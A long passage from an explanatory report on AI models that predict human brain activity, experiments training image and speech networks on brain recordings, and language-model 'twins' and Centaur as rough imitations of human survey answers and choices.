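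Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the training hours per person, and d'Ascoli and colleagues saw no plateau. Each doubling of the data therefore adds the same amount of accuracy, so going from 32 to 64 hours helps only as much as going from 16 to 32. More scans should keep improving the model, but each extra hour will add less.

The team also ran classic experiments on the model. They showed it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words for one second each. For each category, they subtracted the predicted response to the other categories from the predicted response to that one. This identified the same regions as earlier studies. The predicted responses peaked five seconds after each picture, as expected, although the five-second shift in the training data partly guarantees this. In language experiments, the model correctly predicted that sentences produce a more left-sided response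 than lists of words.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) generated the images that the model predicts will most excite a given region. The images for the face area contained facial features, and those for a motion area contained streaks. These are good signs, but the study did not show the images to people in a scanner, whereas the mouse researchers tested theirs on living neurons.

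The model predicts brain activity less well when a person is performing a task. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compared the model's predictions with parts of a published experiment on how people perceive visualisations. The predictions matched the experiment's results mostly in perceptual regions. The participants had been answering questions, and there was no established way to give those questions to the model.

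TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model a person who acts, a limitation that d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge and that follows from the training data. Its predictions of brain activity also can't easily be used to predict behaviour. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) tested whether people replay the parts of videos for which the model predicts the strongest overall brain response, and found that they don't.

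Meta is now funding scans of people doing more active tasks. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) announces that nine research teams will scan people while they play games and solve problems. The programme has $15 million in total funding and is separate from the Stanford project, despite its name.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced its own project on 2 November 2026. It aims to train a foundation model of the human brain on 14,000 hours of recordings, which it plans to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors, including the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, are paying for the project. The Transmitter reports that Stanford would not disclose the amount.

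Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to combine 7-tesla fMRI, to locate brain activity, with a wearable MEG helmet, to measure its timing. There will be ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The resulting model should be less passive than TRIBE v2. The institute plans to test it on new conditions and other laboratories' data, compare it with simpler models, and release the data and models to researchers.

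The project's "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model forced to match fMRI, MEG and behaviour together will predict brain activity in finer detail than any of them measures, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. Matching all three should rule out some models that fit only one. But if one neuron in a voxel fires more and a similar neighbour fires less, the fMRI and MEG signals could both stay the same. The model would have to get such details from its own assumptions, and researchers would need recordings from implanted electrodes to check them.

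The Transmitter reported on the day of the announcement that questions remained about the project's feasibility and scientific utility. The schedule is demanding, with an average of 140 hours per person, or seventy two-hour visits. Nine days later, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone. The gain in accuracy is also hard to forecast. The four people who contributed most to TRIBE v2's training spent about 67 hours each in the scanner, so Stanford would only double the hours per person, and some of those hours will be MEG. Any improvement beyond what the extra hours bring would have to come from the better scanner, the additional people or the richer tasks.

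Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it. Bing Brunton, who led the digital sphinx work, and Patrick Mineault debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). They also discussed whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

### Are these digital twins?

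Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model "a digital twin of human neural activity". The Rothschild Hospital Foundation applies the term to any model that predicts a person's brain activity under given conditions. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) sets a much more demanding standard, a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt.

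TRIBE v2 predicts brain scans rather than the activity of individual neurons, so it is not a digital twin in the sense used for the mouse models. Its shared weights don't represent a particular person either. The versions retrained on one person's scans come closest to being digital twins, but they model only that person's scans.

Much of the information in TRIBE v2 also comes from sources other than brain scans. Llama has learned from human writing which words and sentences have similar meanings. If a brain region responds to meaning, TRIBE v2 can predict the region's activity by learning which of Llama's features correlate with that activity, even if Llama and the brain process meaning in completely different ways. Beating a linear model doesn't show how much these features contribute, because the linear model used them too. A better test would be to replace the three AI models with untrained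 copies and measure how far accuracy falls.

At least one step in the model cannot resemble what a brain does. Wav2Vec-BERT processes sound in one-minute chunks, so its features for a given moment also contain information about sounds the person hasn't heard yet. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that TRIBE v2 doesn't directly explain how receptors, anatomical connections or the balance between excitation and inhibition produce the activity it predicts.

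Better scores alone may not solve this problem. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) summarises a review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. They point out that very different models can seem equally consistent with the same brain data, and recommend finding images or sounds on which the models disagree and showing those to people. This would help to choose between models that predict different scans, but not between models that predict the same scan from different neural activity. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) suggests treating AI models as organisms to experiment on, which can include retraining them on brain scans.

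### What the defenders say they are for

Many of the proposed uses don't require a model to work like a brain. Scanner time is expensive, and d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using TRIBE v2 to try out a study before recruiting anyone. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, Nancy Kanwisher and Josh McDermott already use other AI models to pilot experiments and to design the images and sounds they will present to people. This seems sensible for studies of perception, where TRIBE v2 has performed best, as long as researchers still test their final conclusions on people.

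The medical goals are more ambitious. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation argues that neurology and psychiatry need a model of the healthy brain to build on, and that predicting neural activity is a prerequisite for brain-computer interfaces. Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, told Chan that the aim is to learn where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one.

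Stanford couldn't answer Yamins's question with a model built like TRIBE v2, because switching off one part would leave the rest unchanged, as in the mouse twins. It would need a model in which regions affect one another, and would have to check that model against what happens when doctors stimulate real brains.

Models that take scans as input also give reason for caution. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about 2,100 hours of data to fill in hidden parts of scans. They compared it and six other foundation models on diagnosing autism, ADHD, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from a few minutes of scanning at rest. All seven struggled to beat a simple method based on how strongly activity in different regions rises and falls together. The models did much better at identifying what task a person was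 doing. Scans of people performing varied tasks might reveal more about disease than scans at rest, but this has not yet been shown in patients.

Another approach uses a less detailed model that researchers can intervene on. An international team built "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people from 16 countries, according to a Chinese news report, *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026). Each twin has 90 connected regions governed by biological equations, and the team adjusted its settings until the simulated scans resembled the person's scans at rest. Researchers can change a setting, such as the strength of inhibition, and see how the simulated activity responds. The fitted settings differed between healthy people and people with dementia, but the team has yet to test whether a twin can predict how the person's brain will change over time or after treatment.

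## Experiments that train AI on brain recordings

TRIBE v2 uses AI models to predict brain activity. Researchers have also tried the reverse, using recorded brain activity to train AI models. They hope that a network trained to process pictures or speech more like a brain will pick up some of the brain's strengths, such as recognising objects in noisy pictures. The gains so far are mostly modest, and researchers have reproduced some of them without any brain data.

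### Adding a brain to the training objective

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Most of these experiments add a second loss, which measures how far the network is from a brain:

total loss = task loss + *α* × brain loss

The weight *α* sets how much the brain data influence training. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and setting it too high makes the network worse at its task.

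Researchers can define the brain loss by how well the network predicts recorded responses. They attach a simple readout to one of the network's layers to predict each neuron's activity. If a neuron fires 6 spikes for a picture and the readout predicts 4, the squared error is (6 − 4)² = 4. Training adjusts both the network and the readout to reduce this error.

Alternatively, they can compare pairs of pictures. If two pictures produce similar patterns of activity in the brain, they should also produce similar patterns in the network. Let *B* be the similarity in the brain and *S* the similarity in the network, both on a scale from −1 to 1. One version of the loss is:

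brain loss = (arctanh *S* − arctanh *B*)²

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a difference between 0.8 and 0.9 counts for more than one between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose *B* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.2. The brain loss is (0.20 − 1.10)², or about 0.80. With a task loss of 0.5 and an *α* of 2, the total loss is 2.1. If training raises *S* to 0.6 without changing the task loss, the total loss falls to about 0.83.

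Matching similarities constrains the network more tightly than predicting neurons through a readout. Suppose a layer has two features and represents picture A as (1, 1) and picture B as (1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0. If the second feature shrinks to a tenth of its size, the similarity rises to 0.98, but a readout can compensate by multiplying that feature by ten, which leaves its predictions of the neurons unchanged.

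### Learning from a mouse's visual cortex

*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) used similarity matching to make an image classifier more robust. The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time. Most photographs appeared only once and single responses are noisy, so the researchers first trained a model, a simpler forerunner of the mouse twins, to predict the neurons' responses. They then calculated the similarities from its predictions.

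The classifier was a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, trained to sort small greyscale images into ten categories. At the highest level of random noise, the network trained with the brain loss classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without it. It did slightly worse than that network on clean images. When the team used similarities from the raw recordings instead of from the predictive model, most of the benefit disappeared.

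They also tested adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm searches for a tiny change to a picture that makes the network misclassify it. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that worked, as a fraction of the full range from black to white. A larger number means a more robust network.

| Training | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| Matched to another image network (VGG19) | 0.0028 |
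| Matched to shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| Matched to mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The shuffled similarities contain no information about which pictures evoke similar activity in the mouse's brain, yet they produced more than half of the improvement in resistance to attacks. Almost any constraint of this kind would therefore provide much of the same benefit.

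Adversarial training, the usual defence, also trains the network on pictures altered to fool it. It produced a network more than eight times as robust as the mouse-trained one on this measure. But it takes a lot of computation, and Li and colleagues point out that it protects much less well against kinds of change it wasn't designed for.

### Replacing the mouse

Zhe Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), including several of the same researchers, later looked for the source of the benefit in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They attacked the mouse-trained network again, this time forcing it towards a particular wrong category. Fooling it took an average change of 3.1 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary network. The improvement survived a strong attack, but both changes are tiny.

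The mouse-trained network seemed to rely more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail. To test this, the team combined the coarse parts of one picture with the fine parts of another and checked which picture determined the answer. The mouse-trained network's answer matched the coarse picture more often. This makes sense because mice have blurry vision, and relying on coarse patterns would help the network resist random noise and many attacks, which mainly alter fine detail.

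If so, blurring alone should make a network more robust, without mouse brain recordings. The team put a fixed blurring filter in front of an ordinary network, which made it about as robust as several specialised methods did on small images. Blurring accounted for less of the robustness on larger images, and too much blurring made performance worse.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, replaced the mouse data more directly. They noticed that the similarities from Li's predictive model had a correlation of 0.83 with simple similarities between the pictures' pixels, so they kept Li's loss but used pixel similarities to set the targets. Pairs of pictures with a pixel similarity above 0.8 got a target close to 1, pairs below −0.8 got a target close to −1, and all others got 0.

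This rule helped as much as the mouse data did against random noise and two kinds of attack. Neither method helped against a third attack, called SimBA. The result is strong evidence that, at least for this classifier, the mouse recordings supplied a useful constraint that engineers could have written in one line.

### Monkey neurons

Monkeys see much finer detail than mice, so recordings from their neurons may be more useful for training AI. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used electrode recordings of 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed about 24,000 photographs. They trained a VGG-19 network to sort pictures into 200 categories and predict the neurons' responses at the same time. As in the mouse work, they first trained a separate model to predict the neurons' responses, then used it to generate responses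 to all 100,000 pictures in the classification dataset.

The test used 14 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, that had not appeared in training. For each kind, the team divided the network's accuracy by an ordinary network's, then averaged the 14 ratios.

| Training | Relative accuracy on distorted pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 49.3% |
| With monkey responses predicted by a model | 118% | 46.3% |
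| With the same responses shuffled between pictures | 98% | 44.7% |

A relative accuracy of 118% means that a network that was right 20% of the time would now be right about 24% of the time. The network improved on nine of the 14 distortions, but not on those that imitate weather. Using the recorded responses directly gave a smaller gain, to 109%.

Shuffling which responses went with which pictures removed the benefit, so the correct pairing mattered. The benefit against attacks was smaller than in the mouse experiment. Li and colleagues tested this network in 2023 and found that fooling it took an average change of 2.6 brightness levels, compared with 1.9 for an ordinary VGG-19. The network's preference for coarse patterns was also weaker than in the mouse experiment, so blurring probably explains less of its robustness.

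Other V1 experiments are less encouraging. In 2020 Federer and colleagues trained networks on monkey V1 data and found that this made them more accurate and more tolerant of mislabelled training pictures. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reports that random numbers with similar statistics worked about as well as the V1 data.

In 2022, Dapello and colleagues trained the later stages of a network called CORnet-S to match recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques. This area is further along the visual system, and its neurons respond to whole objects and depend less on exactly where the objects appear. The network became more resistant to adversarial attacks, and its behaviour in image tests became more like people's. It also matched IT recordings from animals left out of the training data.

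In *Monkey upload*, Jain and colleagues trained a smaller network, CORnet-Z, to match recordings from V1, IT and the intermediate area V4. Despite its title, the paper is unrelated to emulation. The team tried three ways of measuring the match and tested the networks on 19 distortions. The best method produced statistically reliable gains on only four: contrast, saturation, fog and frost.

Their shuffled control also shows how such controls can be misleading. With a method called deep canonical correlation analysis, shuffling the brain data made the network much less robust. But the network trained with the correct data was no more robust than one trained without brain data, so the difference came from the harm done by the shuffled data. To show a benefit, a brain-trained network has to outperform both an ordinary network and the shuffled control.

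### Human scans and the limits of the blur explanation

Researchers have also trained image networks on fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that they had trained to match scans from seven visual regions. Networks matched to later regions resisted adversarial attacks better than networks matched to V1, ordinary networks, and networks trained with random or shuffled targets. The attacks used projected gradient descent, a strong method that uses full knowledge of the network.

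The team then tested whether a preference for certain levels of detail could explain this. Across the networks, robustness correlated almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.98) with reliance on a middle band of detail that people need to recognise objects. But when the team trained new networks to rely on this band, robustness fell. Training networks to rely on coarse detail raised robustness slightly, even though it changed their preferences much more than training on the scans had.

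Blurring therefore can't account for most of the benefit from these scans. Shao and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from how the later visual regions organise objects, with different views of the same object close together and different objects easy to separate. They had earlier found that copying only the coarse features of this organisation was enough to reproduce the general pattern of robustness. If that holds up, engineers might again be able to replace the brain data with a simpler rule.

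A more robust network isn't necessarily more like a brain, either. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained networks predict monkey V1 neurons better than ordinary ones, although their training used no brain data. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine such networks against V4 and IT and found no improvement. There may also be a limit to how much robustness networks can gain from imitating brain representations, since *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) argues that the representations in these networks may already be as robust as biological ones. In that case, much of a brain's resistance to attacks would have to come from how it combines or reads out the activity of its neurons.

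The best argument for training on brain data is that engineers can't anticipate every distortion a network will have to handle. Training on one kind of noise often gives little protection against another, but the networks trained on monkey brain recordings improved on distortions that weren't in their training data. So far, though, none of the experiments described here shows that training on brain data works better than the best ordinary defences.

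### Tuning speech models on brain scans

In language and speech, researchers usually take a trained model and train it further on brain data. An early example is *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019), in which Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe trained the language model BERT to predict fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading. The resulting model predicted activity in language areas better than the original BERT did.

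Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tested whether training on brain scans also makes a model more capable. They called the method brain-tuning and applied it to three speech models with about 90 million parameters each, namely Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound. The scans came from eight people who each listened to 27 radio stories, 6.4 hours in total. The team trained a separate version of each model on each person's scans.

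During tuning, the model receives 16 seconds of audio from a story and predicts the brain scan that followed. The loss is the error in this prediction, with no separate task loss, so the model keeps its earlier abilities only because it starts with them and the tuning is brief.

Before tuning, speech models predict activity in language areas mostly from the sound of words. The team measured this by removing information about sound from the model and checking how far its brain score fell. If the score drops from 0.30 to 0.12, for example, sound accounted for 60% of the original score. Brain-tuning reduced this share in all three models, which suggests that they relied more on meaning. It also raised the scores of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT in language areas by about 30%, but Whisper's score did not rise significantly.

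The tuned models also did better on tests unrelated to the brain, including recognising speech, identifying words and classifying types of sentence. They did not improve at recognising emotion, which depends largely on tone of voice. Whisper improved substantially on these tests although its brain score did not change, so the brain score is not a reliable guide to what a model gains from tuning.

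The controls are better than in much of the vision work:

- **Mismatched scans.** Tuning on scans from the wrong parts of the stories generally left the models worse than before.
- **More audio.** Further training on the stories alone made little difference to the tests.
- **A larger speech model.** Tuning on the internal activity of a model with 800 million parameters sometimes helped, but usually less than brain-tuning did.
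- **A text model.** Tuning on the internal activity of GPT-2 or Llama 2 improved two of the tests, the same two on which brain-tuning helped most.

The first three controls make it unlikely that the gains were just a side effect of extra training. The last suggests that the scans contributed information about meaning, which speech models learn little about from sound but scans of language areas reflect. Text also provides this information and is far more plentiful, so a language model trained on much of the internet probably has less to gain from the same scans.

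Moussa and colleagues stress how little data they needed, less than 0.7% of the original training audio. That figure applies to Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, which were trained on 960 hours. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours, so its share is below 0.001%. It is impressive that so little data produced a measurable gain.

There is also far less brain data than text. At 150 words a minute, 6.4 hours of speech contains about 58,000 words, roughly a short novel, while language models train on trillions. Even if people listened to speech throughout the 14,000 hours of recordings that Stanford plans to collect, they would hear only about 126 million words. Counting words understates the amount of data, because each scan contains tens of thousands of measurements. But neighbouring measurements largely repeat each other, and much of the rest is noise. Brain data would be worth collecting for this purpose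 only if a model could learn something from it that it doesn't learn from text.

Two successors from 2026 aim to predict brain activity rather than improve AI. *RABBiT* (2026) uses brain-tuning to build a foundation model that predicts responses to speech in people for whom researchers have few or no scans. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on fMRI helps models predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which track activity far faster than fMRI does. A model that gets better at predicting one kind of measurement after tuning on another has probably learned something about the brain, not just the scanner. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) instead studies the consequences of a poor match between language models and the brain.

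### Scans of people making moral judgments

If scans of people listening to stories can teach a model about meaning, scans of people making moral judgments might teach it something about values. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, using scans from a 2013 study in which participants read short descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each from 1 to 4.

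The team used four language models from the BERT family, with between 108 million and 864 million parameters. They trained some versions to predict the scans, some to answer moral questions from a benchmark called ETHICS, and some to do both. They then tested how well the models answered new ETHICS questions and how well their internal activity predicted scans held back from training. The table gives average results for the three larger models.

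| Model | ETHICS accuracy, trained on ETHICS only | ETHICS accuracy, trained on ETHICS and scans | Brain score before training | Brain score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The small gains in accuracy for two models are not convincing, because results varied greatly from run to run and RoBERTa's best run was slightly more accurate without the scans (91.8%) than with them (91.4%). Brain scores did not improve significantly for any model, and they were no higher in regions linked to moral reasoning than in the visual regions used as a control.

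Karpov and colleagues call their attempt unsuccessful and conclude that the field needs more data on moral reasoning. They may be right, but the models were also small by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about what scans could do for a modern language model. It was also a weak test of whether a more brain-like model would have better moral judgment, because the scans did not even change how closely the models matched the brain.

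An fMRI scan taken while someone reads about a theft mixes signals from reading, memory and attention with those from any moral judgment, and more data might not separate them. The participant's rating records the judgment directly and costs almost nothing to collect. Scans would be worth using only if they contained information about people's values that the ratings leave out. To test this, researchers could train one model on the ratings and another on both the ratings and the scans, then compare how well each predicts the judgments of new people.

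## Language models as rough copies of human behaviour

Almost everything people have written is a record of human behaviour, as are the ratings participants gave in Karpov's study when they judged an action right or wrong. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text without any data from brains, so some writers describe them as crude emulations of the people who wrote it.

### From predicting text to imitating its authors

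The boldest version of the idea is in the blog post *A Cosmic Echo*, which describes text as "the residue of thought" and concludes that a model trained only on text is a very low-fidelity mind upload of humanity collectively, rather than of any one person. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, a forum post about emulated people ("ems"), more modestly treats language models as learners that imitate humans, and takes their success as a sign that humanlike thinking doesn't require a brainlike architecture. In an essay quoted in *speaking with ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the models ghosts distilled from humanity's documents, and suggests that they may relate to animals as planes do to birds.

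A more careful version comes from Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*. With one further step, it becomes an argument for emulation:

1. People write for a purpose, so their words depend on what they believe, want and intend.
2. Working out a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions helps a model predict the next word, so training encourages it.
3. The model's estimate of the writer then influences the text it generates.
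4. A model that does this well enough will respond as the writers would have, and is therefore a low-fidelity emulation of them.

Andreas argues for something close to the first three premises, but says that models behave this way only sometimes and approximately. The fourth premise goes further, and Andreas explicitly denies that language models are humanlike in any general sense.

To illustrate the second and third premises, Andreas trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one list of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the lists contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements by one author, with no label showing the author's type.

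The network learned to tell the authors apart anyway. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token (the unit of text it reads). This is about as well as any reader could do, if each token is one statement and the lists are equally long and don't overlap. An author who believes both lists will pick five statements in a row from the same list one time in 16. Such authors wrote a third of the articles, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the resulting articles contained only that type's beliefs.

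Something similar happens with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and it classified film reviews with 92% accuracy. Setting the unit to a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. These experiments support premises 2 and 3 for simple beliefs and attitudes, but not for a whole personality.

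The fourth premise is much weaker. Under this report's definition, an emulation has to reproduce the causal process behind the behaviour, and predicting what someone will write is a different task from writing it. Suppose an author multiplies two large primes and writes down the product, followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply, but a model that processes text from left to right would have to factorise the product to predict the primes, which is far harder. A perfect predictor would need abilities that the author lacked, so it can't simply be a copy of the author.

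The model also doesn't correspond to any single author. Andreas's network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, although it could write as an author who did. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces this view to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer Janus, among others. Janus called language models simulators. On this view, the characters in the text may have goals, but the model producing them need not share those goals, much as the laws of physics don't share the goals of the people subject to them.

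### Agents built from interviews

A general model might still imitate a particular person if it had enough information about them. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To create each person's agent, the researchers put that person's entire transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to answer as them.

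Participants and agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The agents chose the same answer as their participant 68.85% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. But people don't always agree with themselves. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided the agents' accuracy by the participants' consistency:

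normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

In other words, a typical participant would repeat about 144 of the 177 answers, and the agent would match about 122.

Agents could reach much of this score without the interview. Those given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interviews closed about half of the remaining gap to 1.

The maximum score can also be higher than 1. Suppose someone has firm opinions on a set of yes-or-no questions but ticks the wrong box 10% of the time. Two attempts at the survey would agree on 82% of the answers (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicted the person's real opinion would match either attempt 90% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of about 1.1 (0.9 / 0.82). The agents' score of 0.85 may therefore be further from perfect imitation than it appears.

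A revised version of the paper uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was only 69.4% accurate when given the interviews. The small gain suggests that accuracy is limited mainly by how much information the model has about the person, though the questions may not have been exactly the same in both versions. The interviews contain direct answers to only about one question in ten, and give the model some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

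The agents did worst in games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the revised agents' predictions were off by 0.28 on average, no better than predicting the group's average choice for everyone. People's own choices changed by only 0.21 between the two sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people say they value but not how those values affect their choices when something is at stake.

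### Survey twins and the people they represent

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, with less favourable results, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their "digital twins" are language models, each prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, not digital twins in the neuroscientific sense. The team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article.

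They measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the person's and the twin's answers by the range of the answer scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated how well differences between the twins matched differences between the people for each outcome.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
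|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. The correlation is more informative. At about 0.20, it means the predictions account for only 4% of the differences between people. Some of the remaining differences are noise, because people answer inconsistently. But even if answers to the same question correlated at only 0.5 from one occasion to the next, adjusting for this inconsistency with the same kind of correction used for the mouse twins would raise the correlation only to about 0.28.

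Giving the twins five hundred answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, missing each person by one point. Twins based on all the answers might give 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order.

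Correlations in this field can also measure different things. Park and colleagues correlated an agent's answers with one person's answers across many questions, and got much higher correlations. Almost everyone rates their family more warmly than their taxes, so a twin that gave the average answer to every question would score well on that measure without any information about the individual. Calculating the correlation across people for each question removes this advantage.

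In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report better results for 500 participants in a long-running German survey, with an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59. These are the best results from 60 ways of building the twins, which differed in the language model, the amount of personal data and other respects. The test questions also came from the same survey as the data used to build the twins, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote many of their tests from scratch. Twins probably work best when a new question resembles one the person has already answered.

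The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and less accurate on questions where one answer looks more socially acceptable.

The twins were also too rational. Their answers reflected facts that their humans didn't know, and they did not show some well-known biases. In one new experiment, the twins did not share people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. They did show this bias strongly in a classic published experiment, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of that experiment. Researchers who test twins only on famous experiments could therefore mistake knowledge of psychology papers for humanlike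 behaviour.

Park and colleagues' revised paper shows that better data can correct some of these faults. Agents based only on demographics gave the same answers as a generic model 75% of the time and as the person they modelled 61% of the time. With both interviews and survey answers, those figures were 64% and 73%, and the spread of the agents' answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. The added data did not reduce the agents' excessive rationality in the money games, and they still exaggerated the effects of experiments, typically by a factor of about five.

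### Centaur, a model trained on experiments

Researchers can also retrain a model on the behaviour of many people instead of describing one person in a prompt. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a Llama language model trained further on written transcripts of psychology experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur outperformed every specialised model it was compared with. Binz and colleagues also reported that it predicted people's choices in experiments with new cover stories, altered rules, and a type of problem absent from its training.

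Centaur made these predictions one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examines how Centaur behaves when it has to complete an experiment by itself. One test was a reversal learning task, in which the option that has been giving better rewards stops doing so and participants have to adapt. Centaur's behaviour diverged systematically from people's, even though it had been trained on tasks of the same general type.

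A program can predict people's choices well and still simulate them poorly. Suppose people repeat their previous choice on 80% of turns. A program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, as long as it sees each real choice before predicting the next. If it plays by itself, it will repeat its first choice forever, even after that option stops giving rewards.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that data generated by models like Centaur are often difficult to distinguish from human data. That may be true of many tasks but false of those that require people to change their minds. The paper also proposes simulating types of people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. This could help in planning experiments, but it would not model any particular person.

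Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. Pirolli argues that it leads towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related point, that a test of outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that gets the same results some other way. The critics are right about the limits of this evidence, but a model can help researchers understand people without thinking like them. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes how Centaur's developers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and an existing psychological theory did not. They used these cases to revise the theory until it predicted as well as Centaur but was still simple enough to understand.

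Centaur seems less useful for imitating individuals. When Peng and colleagues based their twins on it, it did worse than GPT-4.1, possibly because it was built on an older model or because their questions differed from its training data.

### What a text-based copy lacks

A simulated person may not stay the same from one conversation to the next. Andreas points out that a simulated author begins without a commitment to any particular beliefs and acquires them as the text unfolds. An agent built from an interview that never mentions a childhood pet might describe a dog in one conversation and a cat in another. It could still be perfectly consistent within each conversation, because its first answer becomes part of its input. Some enthusiasts write book-length descriptions of themselves and correct the model's mistakes, a practice called sideloading. This adds more facts but still leaves gaps,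 as with the diary model.

The agents also don't learn as people do. For experiments with several steps, Park and colleagues gave each agent a memory made of short written notes on what had happened and how it had responded. These notes can change the agent's next answer, but the model's connection weights stay fixed. In a person, losing money in a game might change the brain in ways that affect habits or trust in strangers for years.

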